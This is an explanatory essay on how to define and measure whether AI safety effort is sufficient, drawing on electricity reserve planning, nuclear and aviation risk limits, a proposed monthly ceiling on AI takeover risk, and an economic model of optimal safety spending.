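# How to measure whether AI safety effort is enough

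## Why "enough" needs a definition before a gap can be measured

AI safety is work that aims to make advanced artificial intelligence less likely to cause catastrophic harm. AI companies do some of this work, and governments and philanthropists pay for more. In the two worst cases that the economist Charles Jones describes, someone uses AI to make a weapon that could kill everyone, such as an engineered virus, or a superhuman AI wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice (Gilson, 2026). Others think such outcomes are so unlikely that they justify little or no special provision. Part of the public argument about AI risk is therefore about whether the world does too little, enough, or too much to reduce it.

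Someone who says "not enough is being done about AI safety" is comparing two amounts without specifying either. The goal might be to prevent human extinction, a disaster that kills a million people, or any serious accident. It might be to hold the yearly chance of that outcome to one in a thousand or to one in a million, and these could require very different amounts of work. The speaker also hasn't said whose work is meant, and one company can do everything a careful company could do while the industry as a whole falls short. No date is given, though an effort that is enough if dangerous systems arrive in twenty years may be far too small if they arrive in two. The unit is missing too, and could be dollars, researchers, computing capacity or tests passed. Two people can agree on every fact about current spending and still disagree about whether it is enough, because they have made different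 assumptions about these things.

Five terms make the blanks easier to handle.

- *Safety effort* is the money, people, computing capacity and time that anyone spends on making AI less likely to cause catastrophic harm.
- An *adequacy threshold* is the stated level of risk, effort or practice at which safety effort begins to count as enough.
- The *response function* is the relation between the amount of safety effort and the risk that remains.
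- An *indicator* is something observable, such as a headcount or a test score, that stands for a quality nobody can observe directly.
- The *gap* is the distance between the threshold and the present state, in the threshold's own unit.

Suppose the threshold is a level of risk. Write $R(E)$ for the risk that remains after effort $E$, and $T$ for the highest risk that the decision-maker accepts. The required effort $E^{*}$ is the smallest effort that brings the risk down to $T$:

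$$E^{*} = \min\{E : R(E) \le T\}$$

If $E_{\text{now}}$ is the present effort, the gap can be expressed as a difference, $E^{*} - E_{\text{now}}$, or as a ratio, $E^{*}/E_{\text{now}}$. The two can give quite different impressions. A laboratory with 2 safety researchers that needs 10 and one with 100 that needs 108 are both eight people short, but the first must multiply its safety staff by 5 and the second by 1.08.

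The formula also has two edge cases, and people in the AI debate hold views close to each. If the baseline risk, $R(0)$, is already below $T$, the required effort is zero and there is no gap. People who think the danger is small hold roughly this view. If no amount of effort brings the risk down to $T$, then $E^{*}$ does not exist and no budget is enough. Someone who believes this will argue for building less, or later, rather than for hiring more safety researchers.

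### How electricity planners do the calculation

Electricity planners face a similar question. They have to decide years ahead how many megawatts of generating capacity a region should have beyond its expected peak demand. If they plan for too little, the operator will at some point have to cut customers off, for example on a freezing night. According to ESIG (2024), an association of power-system specialists, the most common target in North America is one day of shortage in ten years.

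That target is not stated in megawatts, so planners run simulations to find how much capacity would meet it. *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger, 2011) shows the procedure on a real system of about 40,000 megawatts. Planners first pick a reserve margin, which is the capacity above expected peak demand as a percentage of that peak. They then simulate the system hour by hour through 40 historical weather years, each combined with seven assumptions about how wrong the demand forecast might be. They run each of the 280 combinations 400 times, with power stations failing at random, which makes 112,000 simulated years. They count the shortages and repeat the process with other reserve margins to produce a curve that relates spare capacity to the frequency of shortage. This system needs a reserve margin of 14.5%, the point where the curve reaches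 0.1 shortages a year, or one in ten years.

PJM, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people in thirteen US states and Washington, D.C., does a calculation of this kind and then buys the capacity at auction. For 2028/2029, PJM (2026) forecasts a peak of about 165,950 megawatts, and its simulation puts the required reserve at 20%. PJM discounts each type of plant to what it can deliver when the system is under most strain. In its October 2025 study, PJM (2025) credits a nuclear station with 95% of its rated output, onshore wind with 41%, and solar panels that follow the sun with 8%, since most of the risk of shortage falls in winter. The requirement for 2028/2029 comes to 156,013 megawatts, which is lower than the forecast peak because it is measured in discounted megawatts. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the capacity secured by July 2026 at 149,182 megawatts.

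The gap is therefore 6,831 megawatts. PJM needs 1.046 times what it has, and its reserve margin is 14.7% against a required 20%. PJM (2026) explained that the shortfall means it will run the system in 2028 with thinner reserves and a higher risk than the standard allows, not that the lights will go out.

### The three parts, and which of them AI lacks

The planners' calculation has three parts: a target (one shortage in ten years), a response function (the simulated curve) and a measured stock (the megawatts secured). For AI safety, all three are disputed, some more than others.

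The energy research organisation RMI notes that the United States has no national standard for electricity reliability, and that grid operators, state regulators, utilities and regional bodies decide on targets. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) approved a one-day-in-ten-years criterion for a single region. The *Texas Administrative Code* allows one shortage in ten years on average, with an expected maximum length of under 12 hours. The system works because somebody in each region has the authority to choose a target, and planners then use it. In AI, some people want a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, others want to weigh costs against benefits, and others want a list of good practices. Each of these would measure the gap in a different unit.

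The response function is the hardest part. Electricity planners can estimate theirs even though shortages are rare. Carden and colleagues note that most regions have no recent experience of cutting customers off for lack of capacity, so they check their model against near-misses, when capacity ran short and prices jumped. Planners can model a rare catastrophe if they know how its causes behave, and they have decades of records on weather, demand and how often each kind of power station breaks down. AI has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates that combine into the chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows how far the risk would fall if the number of safety researchers doubled, and a sceptic will add that the risk may already be so near zero that it can hardly fall.

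Money and people leave records, but counting them can overstate how much protection they provide. Between the plans for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028, PJM's expected fleet grew by 4,641 megawatts of installed capacity. PJM found that the change in the fleet by itself raised the required reserve by about 1.2 percentage points, because much of the new capacity was solar, which added a good deal to the total but little to supply on winter nights. An observer who counted raw megawatts would have overrated the improvement. A count of safety researchers has the same problem. It would need some equivalent of PJM's discounts before it could indicate much about protection, and no agreed set of discounts exists for AI.

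### Turning a loose word into a measurement

Scientists have had to turn everyday words into measurable quantities many times, and philosophers have described three ways of thinking about the step.

The strictest kind of definition is the *operational definition*, which defines a term by the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman set out the idea in 1927. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge had failed. He therefore had to ask what "pressure" meant where nothing could measure it. He concluded that a concept is the same as the operations that measure it, and that two sets of operations make two concepts even if people use one word for both.

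The standard of "one day in ten years" supports his point, because it sounds exact but can be read in two ways. Most planners take it to mean one event per decade, but others take it to mean 24 hours of shortage per decade, spread over several events. On the 40,000-megawatt system, the first reading requires a reserve of 14.5% and the second only 10%. With peak demand of about 36,000 megawatts, the difference is about 1,600 megawatts of power stations.

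Few philosophers now accept the strict doctrine, partly because it makes bad definitions impossible to criticize. If an experimenter defines an animal's hunger as the hours since its last meal, two animals that last ate at the same time count as equally hungry, even if one has run all day and the other has slept. Similarly, someone could define safety effort as the number of papers with "alignment" in the title, which would be exact but would miss most of what people want to know.

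The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a looser account, which he called *explication*. He described it in 1950 as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The new concept should be exact, close enough to the old one to serve the same uses, fruitful for further reasoning, and otherwise as simple as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives Carnap's example of how concepts usually develop, from "warm" to "warmer than" to "25 degrees". It also stresses that there is no one correct explication. Several can coexist for different purposes, and a concept needs explication only when it is too vague for the job at hand. On this view, a threshold for "enough" should be chosen to serve the decision that a company, a legislature or a donor has to make, rather than to capture what the word really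 means.

Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept in this way is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many problems arise only because ordinary words are vague, and disappear when the words improve. He may be right about philosophy, but Strawson's objection has some merit in policy. If a minister asks whether enough is being done to prevent an AI catastrophe and a company answers that it has met its hiring target for safety staff, the company has changed the subject. Carnap's requirement that the new concept stay close to the old one guards against this, but closeness is a matter of degree.

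*Construct validity* is the degree to which an indicator measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, reserved the idea for cases in which no available measure is fully adequate. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must use other evidence to rule out rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Similarly, a payroll is enough to show that a company employs 50 safety researchers. Using that number to show that the company takes safety seriously requires evidence that it doesn't just reflect the company's size or a generous use of the job title.

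Cronbach and Meehl add that the people who use a measure must mean roughly the same thing by the quality it measures, which matters a great deal for AI. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test works and the first that it does not. Suppose one person calls a model "safe" if it refuses to help build weapons, and another if it has no hidden aims of its own. A test of refusals may convince the first person that the model is safe, but it should not convince the second.

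### Enough is not the same as best

A threshold divides amounts into sufficient and insufficient. An optimum is the single best amount, beyond which another unit of effort costs more than the harm it prevents. People confuse the two, but the power grid shows how much they can differ. Carden and colleagues added up the costs of idle plant, emergency purchases and lost supply, and found that a 12% reserve had the lowest average cost for the system they studied. A planner who holds that reserve passes the 24-hours-per-decade standard but fails the one-event-per-decade standard.

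The electricity industry disagrees about which of these should govern. TIEC, a group of large industrial electricity users in Texas, told the state's regulator that a reliability standard without an economic basis is "plucked out of thin air". History gives them some support, since the only justification Carden and colleagues found in the literature for one-in-ten was that customers had grown used to about that level. The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements* summarises a later study by the same consultants and others. That study found the economic optimum significantly below the one-in-ten reserve unless regulators also put a value on avoiding very expensive years. But it found total costs nearly flat over a wide range of reserves, so the optimum is hard to locate and a small miss adds little cost. A threshold is cruder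 but easier to check, and it does not require anyone to put a price on the harm.

The risk threshold and the optimum differ most when safety effort does not work. Suppose that AI risk was high and safety research had no effect on it. No amount of research would be enough to meet a risk threshold, but the optimal amount to spend on it would be zero. Someone who says "we should spend zero" may therefore still think AI is dangerous.

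### Can one know that a gap exists without knowing its size?

An obvious objection is that we may not need a definition to see that the world does too little about AI risk, just as we can see that a bath is not full without knowing how many litres it holds. Demanding a definition may then be a way of putting off the work.

The objection is partly right, because saying that a gap exists requires only a comparison, such as Carnap's "warmer than", and not a scale of degrees. Good measurement can also begin before a definition is finished. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people developed the thermometer after noticing that a column of mercury rose when things felt hotter. They then found that the mercury was more consistent than their own sense of heat, and only later had a theory of heat. Electricity planners have used the one-in-ten standard since about the 1940s and still disagree about what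 it means.

When the threshold for "enough" is disputed, we can claim that a gap exists only if every plausible threshold lies above the present level. For the 40,000-megawatt system, the candidate thresholds are 10%, 12% and 14.5%. A planner with a reserve of 5% is short by all three and can say so before anyone settles the definition. A planner with 13% has enough by two of them but not the third, and measuring the power stations further won't settle whether that is enough. Doubt about the response function widens the range of reserves in dispute. Carden and colleagues report that different choices of input can move a target by four percentage points in either direction, so a reserve of 8%, which is below all three thresholds, might still be enough.

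Jones comes close to making the bath argument about AI explicitly. He told Gilson that he cannot give the right figure for spending on AI risk, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Yet in about a third of the scenarios in his own spending model, the best amount is zero, because the risk is negligible or the effort would not work. His plausible values therefore lie on both sides of present spending. This doesn't refute him, because someone who does not know which scenario is true can still have good reason to spend more, just as people insure houses that will probably not burn down. But that reason depends on how much weight each scenario deserves, and a person who gives most of the weight to the zero scenarios can use the same model and find no gap. Those who say that enough is being done likewise need to show that every plausible threshold lies at or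 below the present level, or to make their own argument about weights.

Safety effort also has more than one dimension. It can have plenty of money but too little time, or be well staffed but badly directed, so "more" has no single meaning even among people who agree that something is missing. Knowing that a gap exists also doesn't tell anyone how much to add. The grid operator PJM needed a figure in megawatts for the special procurement it planned for September 2026 to help with its shortfall.

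## Thresholds set by how much risk is tolerated

A threshold for AI can limit the probability of catastrophe over a stated period, much as electricity planners limit shortages to one in ten years. That limit is the decision-maker's *risk tolerance*, the $T$ in the formula $R(E) \le T$. Because the threshold applies to the harm itself, people don't have to agree beforehand on which kinds of safety work matter. However, a statement such as "we accept 1%" is not yet an enforceable rule.

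### From a probability to a rule

A risk threshold must specify a harm, a period and a unit of exposure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other dangerous industries define these. A regulator can define the harm as an outcome, such as a number of deaths, or as an event that may lead to it, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The likelihood of the event is usually easier to estimate, but an acceptable likelihood is harder to set because it depends on how often the event would lead to deaths.

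The period and the unit of exposure matter because risk accumulates. Aviation regulators count per hour of flight and nuclear regulators per year of running a reactor. Let $p$ be the probability of the harm in one period, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one period is $1 - p$, so the probability of at least one catastrophe in $n$ periods is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

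For a risk of 1% a month, the formula gives these totals:

| Duration | One company at 1% a month | Three companies, each at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| 36 months | 30.4% | 66.2% |

The right-hand column counts each company as a separate source of risk. If a shared flaw could make all three fail together, their risks would overlap and the total would be lower.

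Small annual risks can also add up across many reactors and years. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the objective of keeping the chance of a large-scale core melt below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 100 reactors ran exactly at that limit for 30 years, the chance of at least one such melt would be 26%.

Finally, someone has to divide the total allowed risk among its possible sources. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launch rules, which used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of flying debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. The narrower the danger a limit covers, the stricter the limit has to be. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety applied this idea when it supported the principle that no single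 issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10% of the risk allowed under any safety objective.

### Where other fields got their numbers

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from historical data, a method called *revealed preferences*. He argued that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths by trial and error, so past statistics should show what people tolerate. From US data he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

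These figures did not hold up well. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis on Starr's own data. Part of his evidence for the third power was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. After subtracting the $2 an hour that a miner would earn for the basic work, they found a roughly straight-line relation between danger and extra pay. The best fit was a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities in general and about 6 for involuntary ones, though the second figure was based on only three usable data points. The data were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen accepted that people care whether they chose a risk, but they thought any fixed ratio was speculative. They added that Starr had hedged his numbers more carefully than those who cited him.

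Another way to set a threshold is to ask people what risk they accept. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 83 US residents recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). They told participants that a risk is acceptable when making the activity safer is no longer worth the cost, and asked how many times safer or riskier each activity would have to be to reach that point. Participants who had first rated the risks wanted nuclear power to be 2.5 times safer and motor vehicles 7.9 times safer. They thought commercial aviation could be somewhat riskier than it is.

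Some of the answers are hard to use as policy. The same group wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but was content, on average, with the present risk of smoking. A more durable finding, from both studies, is that people reacted most to dread (harm that is catastrophic, fatal and out of their control) and to novelty and scientific uncertainty. An AI catastrophe would have all of these features, so a survey would probably produce a strict limit. That limit might reflect people's fear of the subject more than the size of the risk.

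Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied limits already in use elsewhere, and many now limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

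The NRC was more open than most about how it chose a figure. Its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces the process back to 1954, when Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to decide what that meant. For two decades the regulator did so without numbers, because nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's risk until 1975. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident then brought pressure for an explicit standard.

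In 1980 the advisory committee proposed limits based on the harm from coal, the main alternative to nuclear power. It estimated that pollution from generating ten billion kilowatt hours with coal would kill between 10 and 200 people, and proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two. The final policy of 1986 instead compares the risk from a plant with the other risks its neighbours face. For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The Commission judged these risks low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern about the plant.

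Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation rules limit the probability of failures that prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that limit, it would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

British safety law adds a second test. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Many industries use a framework in which an operator between two such limits must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics call the test vague and say it encourages harmful caution. But it addresses a weakness of a single limit, which is that an operator who has just met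 it has no reason to do more. Under ALARP, an operator between the two limits falls short as long as there is a worthwhile safety measure it hasn't taken.

### What AI companies and laws had by 2024

AI rules have mostly set thresholds for compute or capability rather than risk. A *compute threshold* applies to models trained with more than a given amount of computation. A *capability threshold* applies to models that can do something specific and dangerous, such as giving instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. When Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, the numerical thresholds in law were for compute. The EU AI Act classed general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as posing systemic risk, and a US executive order then in force required reporting above $10^{26}$. The EU act also required measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability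 of the harm, but it set no maximum acceptable probability.

The companies were no more specific. In Seoul that year, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by capabilities or safeguards instead of probability. Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. The closest was Google's 2018 promise to proceed only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they called very vague.

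They recommend using a risk threshold mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator accepts an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points a year in the chance of a biological attack. Analysts then trace the steps by which a model could contribute to an attack and look for the level of capability at which the added risk exceeds that limit. If a model with a certain skill would add 0.05 points, the skill becomes a capability threshold. A company whose model reaches it must add safeguards. Safeguards that removed nine tenths of the added risk would reduce it to 0.005 points, which is within the limit. Day to day, the company tests its models for the skill, which is far easier than estimating the probability of an attack.

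Basing capability thresholds on a tolerated level of risk gives them a justification they otherwise lack. If a company sets its thresholds for hacking and persuasion by intuition, it may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Expressing both risks as probabilities makes them comparable. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide it is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable for a strict rule. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without settling them, for instance by requiring a company that crosses one to notify its board or the regulator.

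### The proposal of 1% a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, goes further and proposes a numerical limit. It describes several ways for the US government to slow AI development, including minimum shares of compute for safety research. The group considers the best option in principle to be a ceiling on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The government would appoint outside assessors with the same access as employees, and each would estimate the risk that a company's operations create over a coming period. A weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below the ceiling, for example 1% a month.

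The group does not show how it reached 1%, but its assumptions are enough to reconstruct the figure. It supposes that assessors expect 18 months, at full speed, between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75%. With the ceiling in place, the group supposes, the chance could fall to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and the chance of getting through all of them must be 60%:

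$$(1 - p)^{54} = 0.60 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.60^{1/54} \approx 0.94\%$$

The 75% is used only for comparison. By the same formula, it corresponds to a risk of about 2.5% a month for each company. To get from 75% to 40%, each company would have to cut its monthly risk by a factor of 2.7, even though 40% is more than half of 75%.

The group says it is highly uncertain about these inputs and offers them only as an example. But the 1% ceiling also assumes that the dangerous period will still last 18 months, even though the ceiling is meant to slow the companies down. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. If pacing used that whole year, the period would last 30 months, or 90 company-months, and three companies at 1% a month would create a total risk of about 60%. Holding the total at 40% would require a ceiling of 0.57%. A fixed monthly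 ceiling can therefore allow more total risk when the companies go slowly, unless the regulator lowers it as the period gets longer.

The number of companies matters in the same way. With five companies over 18 months, the ceiling would again have to be 0.57%. A company that split in two would double its allowance, while two that merged would have to share one. An industry-wide limit would avoid this, but the regulator would then have to divide it among the companies.

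A constant monthly limit also fits badly if most of the risk comes near the end. The group expects the early months to be safer and says the maximum monthly risk would then have to be higher than the average. Suppose each company creates a risk of 0.2% a month for the first year. The limit for the last six months would then be 2.4% a month if the total is to reach the same 40%. The NRC (1998) noted a similar problem in nuclear regulation. Its goals are yearly averages, but a reactor's risk can be much higher for short periods during some kinds of maintenance. It suggested that those periods might need their own limit.

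A ceiling of 1% a month is extremely permissive by the standards of other industries, as the group itself says when it compares its figure with aviation's one in a billion. A company at 1% a month creates an 11.4% risk of takeover each year. If a takeover killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of death from that company would also be 11.4%, which is more than 1,000 times the level at which the UK treats the risk from a nuclear plant as unacceptable. The group responds that even 1% may be very hard to achieve while AI systems are changing so fast. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would judge every company to be far below the ceiling already, and would see the cost of the assessors as the proposal's main effect.

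### Absolute limits and limits relative to rivals

A risk threshold can be absolute, capping the total risk, or relative, capping only the risk that a developer adds. Koessler and colleagues prefer relative thresholds for dangers that AI makes worse but did not create, such as cyberattacks, since a company should not be held responsible for crime that would happen anyway. They would still measure the added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

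The baseline is hard to choose. It could be a world without advanced AI or a world with the models already on the market, which might or might not include the company's own. Koessler and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company was to look for capability gains that would "significantly increase the risk" past "an unacceptable threshold". The first phrase refers to an increase in risk and the second to a level of risk, and neither comes with a number.

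A baseline that includes rivals' models can drift upwards. Suppose each developer allows itself to add 0.1 percentage points of risk beyond what its rivals have already released. After ten releases, total risk has risen by one percentage point, although every release passed its developer's test. Koessler and colleagues warn that the drift could be faster if companies also count the models they expect from rivals, since each company could then behave recklessly in the expectation that others will.

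A company can have a good reason to release a dangerous model if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous one. Holding back would give up revenue and influence and might reduce the world's risk very little. But the resulting level of risk may still be unacceptable, so a measure of whether the whole industry does enough has to cover the total risk from all companies.

The 1% ceiling depends partly on what other countries do. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the target at the level the United States could reach alone if other countries did not regulate adequately. The group would tighten the target if China regulated too and relax it if China sped up. So the 40% is a guess at the best one country can manage, and the group does not claim that this risk is tolerable. Even if three companies each met the ceiling, the world would still face a risk that almost no regulator of another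 industry would permit.

### Checking a very small probability

Critics of numerical limits object that nobody can check whether a company meets them. Experience alone would take too long to show it. An observer would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% a month, and three companies would take more than eight years to accumulate them. Checking aviation's limit the same way would take about three billion flight hours. Investigators can learn from individual plane crashes, but an existential catastrophe would leave no one to correct the estimate.

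Calculated risks can also be badly wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of nuclear regulation, compares Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same reactor design and owner. Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident according to the first calculations, but only twice as likely according to later ones. The NRC's advisory committee acknowledged in 1987 "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk".

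The committee still wanted the goals because it thought they would help regulators make more consistent decisions, as long as regulators left wide safety margins and used the goals to judge regulations rather than individual plants. Under the Commission's policy, the goals also could not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. The policy statement was not a regulation, as the NRC has noted, but it influenced how the agency analysed new requirements. Koessler and colleagues add that assessors can break a large question into smaller ones. For example, separate teams could estimate how much a model helps with each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release. Using separate teams would also make it harder for a company to steer the final answer.

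These replies work better for some thresholds than for others. If the limit is one in a million a year and assessors put the risk at 1%, they could have overestimated it by a factor of 1,000 and the company would still be over the limit. A ceiling of 1% a month leaves much less room for error. In the AI Futures example, a company racing at full speed creates a risk of 2.5% a month and a company that complies creates 0.94%. An error like the one at Watts Bar would hide that difference, and people assessing AI risk have less information than nuclear engineers did. Koessler and colleagues point to the lack of past incidents, the poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and the split of information between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. The AI Futures Project concedes that an existing outside assessment, by the evaluation group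 METR, contains no numerical risk estimates.

A ceiling would also give companies a motive to produce low estimates. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their AI systems safe, and warns that a government could misuse judgement-based assessments to punish a company it dislikes. These incentives, and the difficulty of verifying small probabilities, are reasons not to treat a risk estimate just below the ceiling as proof that a company has done enough. They do not support the view that the risk is negligible, which is also a claim about a small probability and no easier to verify.

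### Who may accept the risk for everyone

The other common objection is that nobody has the right to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of humanity. Nuclear regulation offers a partial model. Congress assigned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define adequate protection, and the Commission consulted the public on its goals. Samuel Chilk (1990), the Commission's secretary, explained in the memorandum *SECY-89-102* that the Commission had meant to define an acceptable level of risk and believed that doing so would also improve public understanding and confidence. People who disagreed with that level could at least find out what it was and who was responsible for it.

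Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI. They answer the objection by pointing out that companies already accept risks for everyone whenever they decide to train or release a model, and do so without giving a number. If no limit is set, companies keep making that decision. Banning them from doing so, as a stricter critic might propose, would also impose a choice on other people, including those who might have benefited from a medicine that AI helped to discover. If everyone's consent were required, any one person could block either a ban or continued development.

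If the US government set a limit on AI risk, most of the people exposed to that risk would have no vote in the US, because an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere. The NRC's goals avoid this problem because they concern people within ten miles of a plant, all of whom live under the government that set the goals. An international agreement on AI would represent more of the people at risk, though the AI Futures Project expects one to take longer to negotiate. An official limit could also make the risk seem approved. A rule like ALARP reduces that danger, since a company below the limit would still have to take every further precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

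Whether safety effort is enough can depend on who sets the threshold. Suppose assessors agree that the leading AI companies together have a 5% chance of killing everyone in the coming year. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million, and by that standard the risk is 50,000 times too high. Under a rule that allows three companies 1% a month each, or about 30% a year in total, the risk is well within the limit and the companies don't have to do anything more.

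## Thresholds set by weighing costs against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis takes the optimal amount of safety effort as the adequacy threshold, so nobody has to name a tolerable level of risk. Let $L$ be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and let $R(E)$ again be the risk that remains after effort $E$, with effort now counted in dollars. The best effort makes the sum of expected loss and spending, $R(E)L + E$, as small as possible, which happens where

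$$-R'(E)\,L = 1$$

The term $-R'(E)$ is the amount of risk that one more dollar removes. To enforce a ceiling, a regulator has to know how much risk a company creates. Applying this rule also requires knowing how much of that risk the next dollar would remove and putting a dollar value on the harm.

### The price of a small risk of death

The price usually comes from the *value of a statistical life*, the sum a society spends to prevent one expected death. It describes small risks spread over many people. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them. US agencies routinely use about $10 million or more when they write safety rules, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

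At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Jones spreads this sum over two decades and gets about 5% of GDP a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model that he built with two colleagues, avoiding the pandemic was worth 28% of GDP.

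However, $100,000 is the most a person would pay to eliminate a 1% risk, and nobody can eliminate the risk from AI, so the right budget depends on how much the spending reduces that risk.

### Jones's choice between consumption and survival

The model has one decision-maker, who stands for the average American, and a danger that arrives once, at the end of a period of $T$ years. The decision-maker has income $y$, spends $x$ of it on reducing the danger, and consumes the rest, $c = y - x$. At the end of the period humanity goes extinct with probability $\delta(x)$. If it survives, the decision-maker enjoys the rest of life, which has value $V$. The problem is to choose the $x$ that gives the most expected satisfaction:

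$$\max_x \; u(y - x) + (1 - \delta(x))\,\beta V$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction from consumption and $\beta$ discounts the future by about 1% a year. More safety spending means less consumption now and a better chance of having a future. At the optimum the two balance:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

This is the rule from the start of the section, with the harm measured as $\beta V / u'(c)$, the value of future life in units of present consumption.

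Jones then assumes a shape for the response function:

$$\delta(x) = (1 - \varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}$$

The first term is risk that no amount of money can remove. The second is removable risk, which shrinks by a constant proportion with each further dollar. $N$ is the number of people who each spend $x$, and $\alpha$ is the effectiveness of their combined spending. Few people have any intuition about $\alpha$, so he derives it from a quantity that is easier to grasp, the share $\xi$ of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its whole GDP on the problem for one year. This gives $\alpha N = -T\ln(1 - \xi)$.

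| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_0$ | Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything (the baseline risk) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| $\varphi$ | Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| $\xi$ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| $T$ | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
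| $V/u'(y)$ | Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |

The 180 comes from dividing $10 million by the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. The figure falls to about 120 after the discount and an adjustment for the fewer years that a 40-year-old who survives the ten-year period will have left.

With this risk function, the condition for the optimum becomes

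$$e^{\alpha N x} = \alpha N \varphi\,\delta_0 \cdot \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)}$$

At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is the return on the first dollar. At baseline, that dollar buys safety worth about 4.2 times its cost (6.93 × 0.005 × 122). As spending rises, the left side grows because the cheapest reductions in risk have already been made. The right side shrinks because each further dollar comes out of a smaller household budget, so people miss it more. The two sides are equal, at about 3, when the country spends 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

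| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
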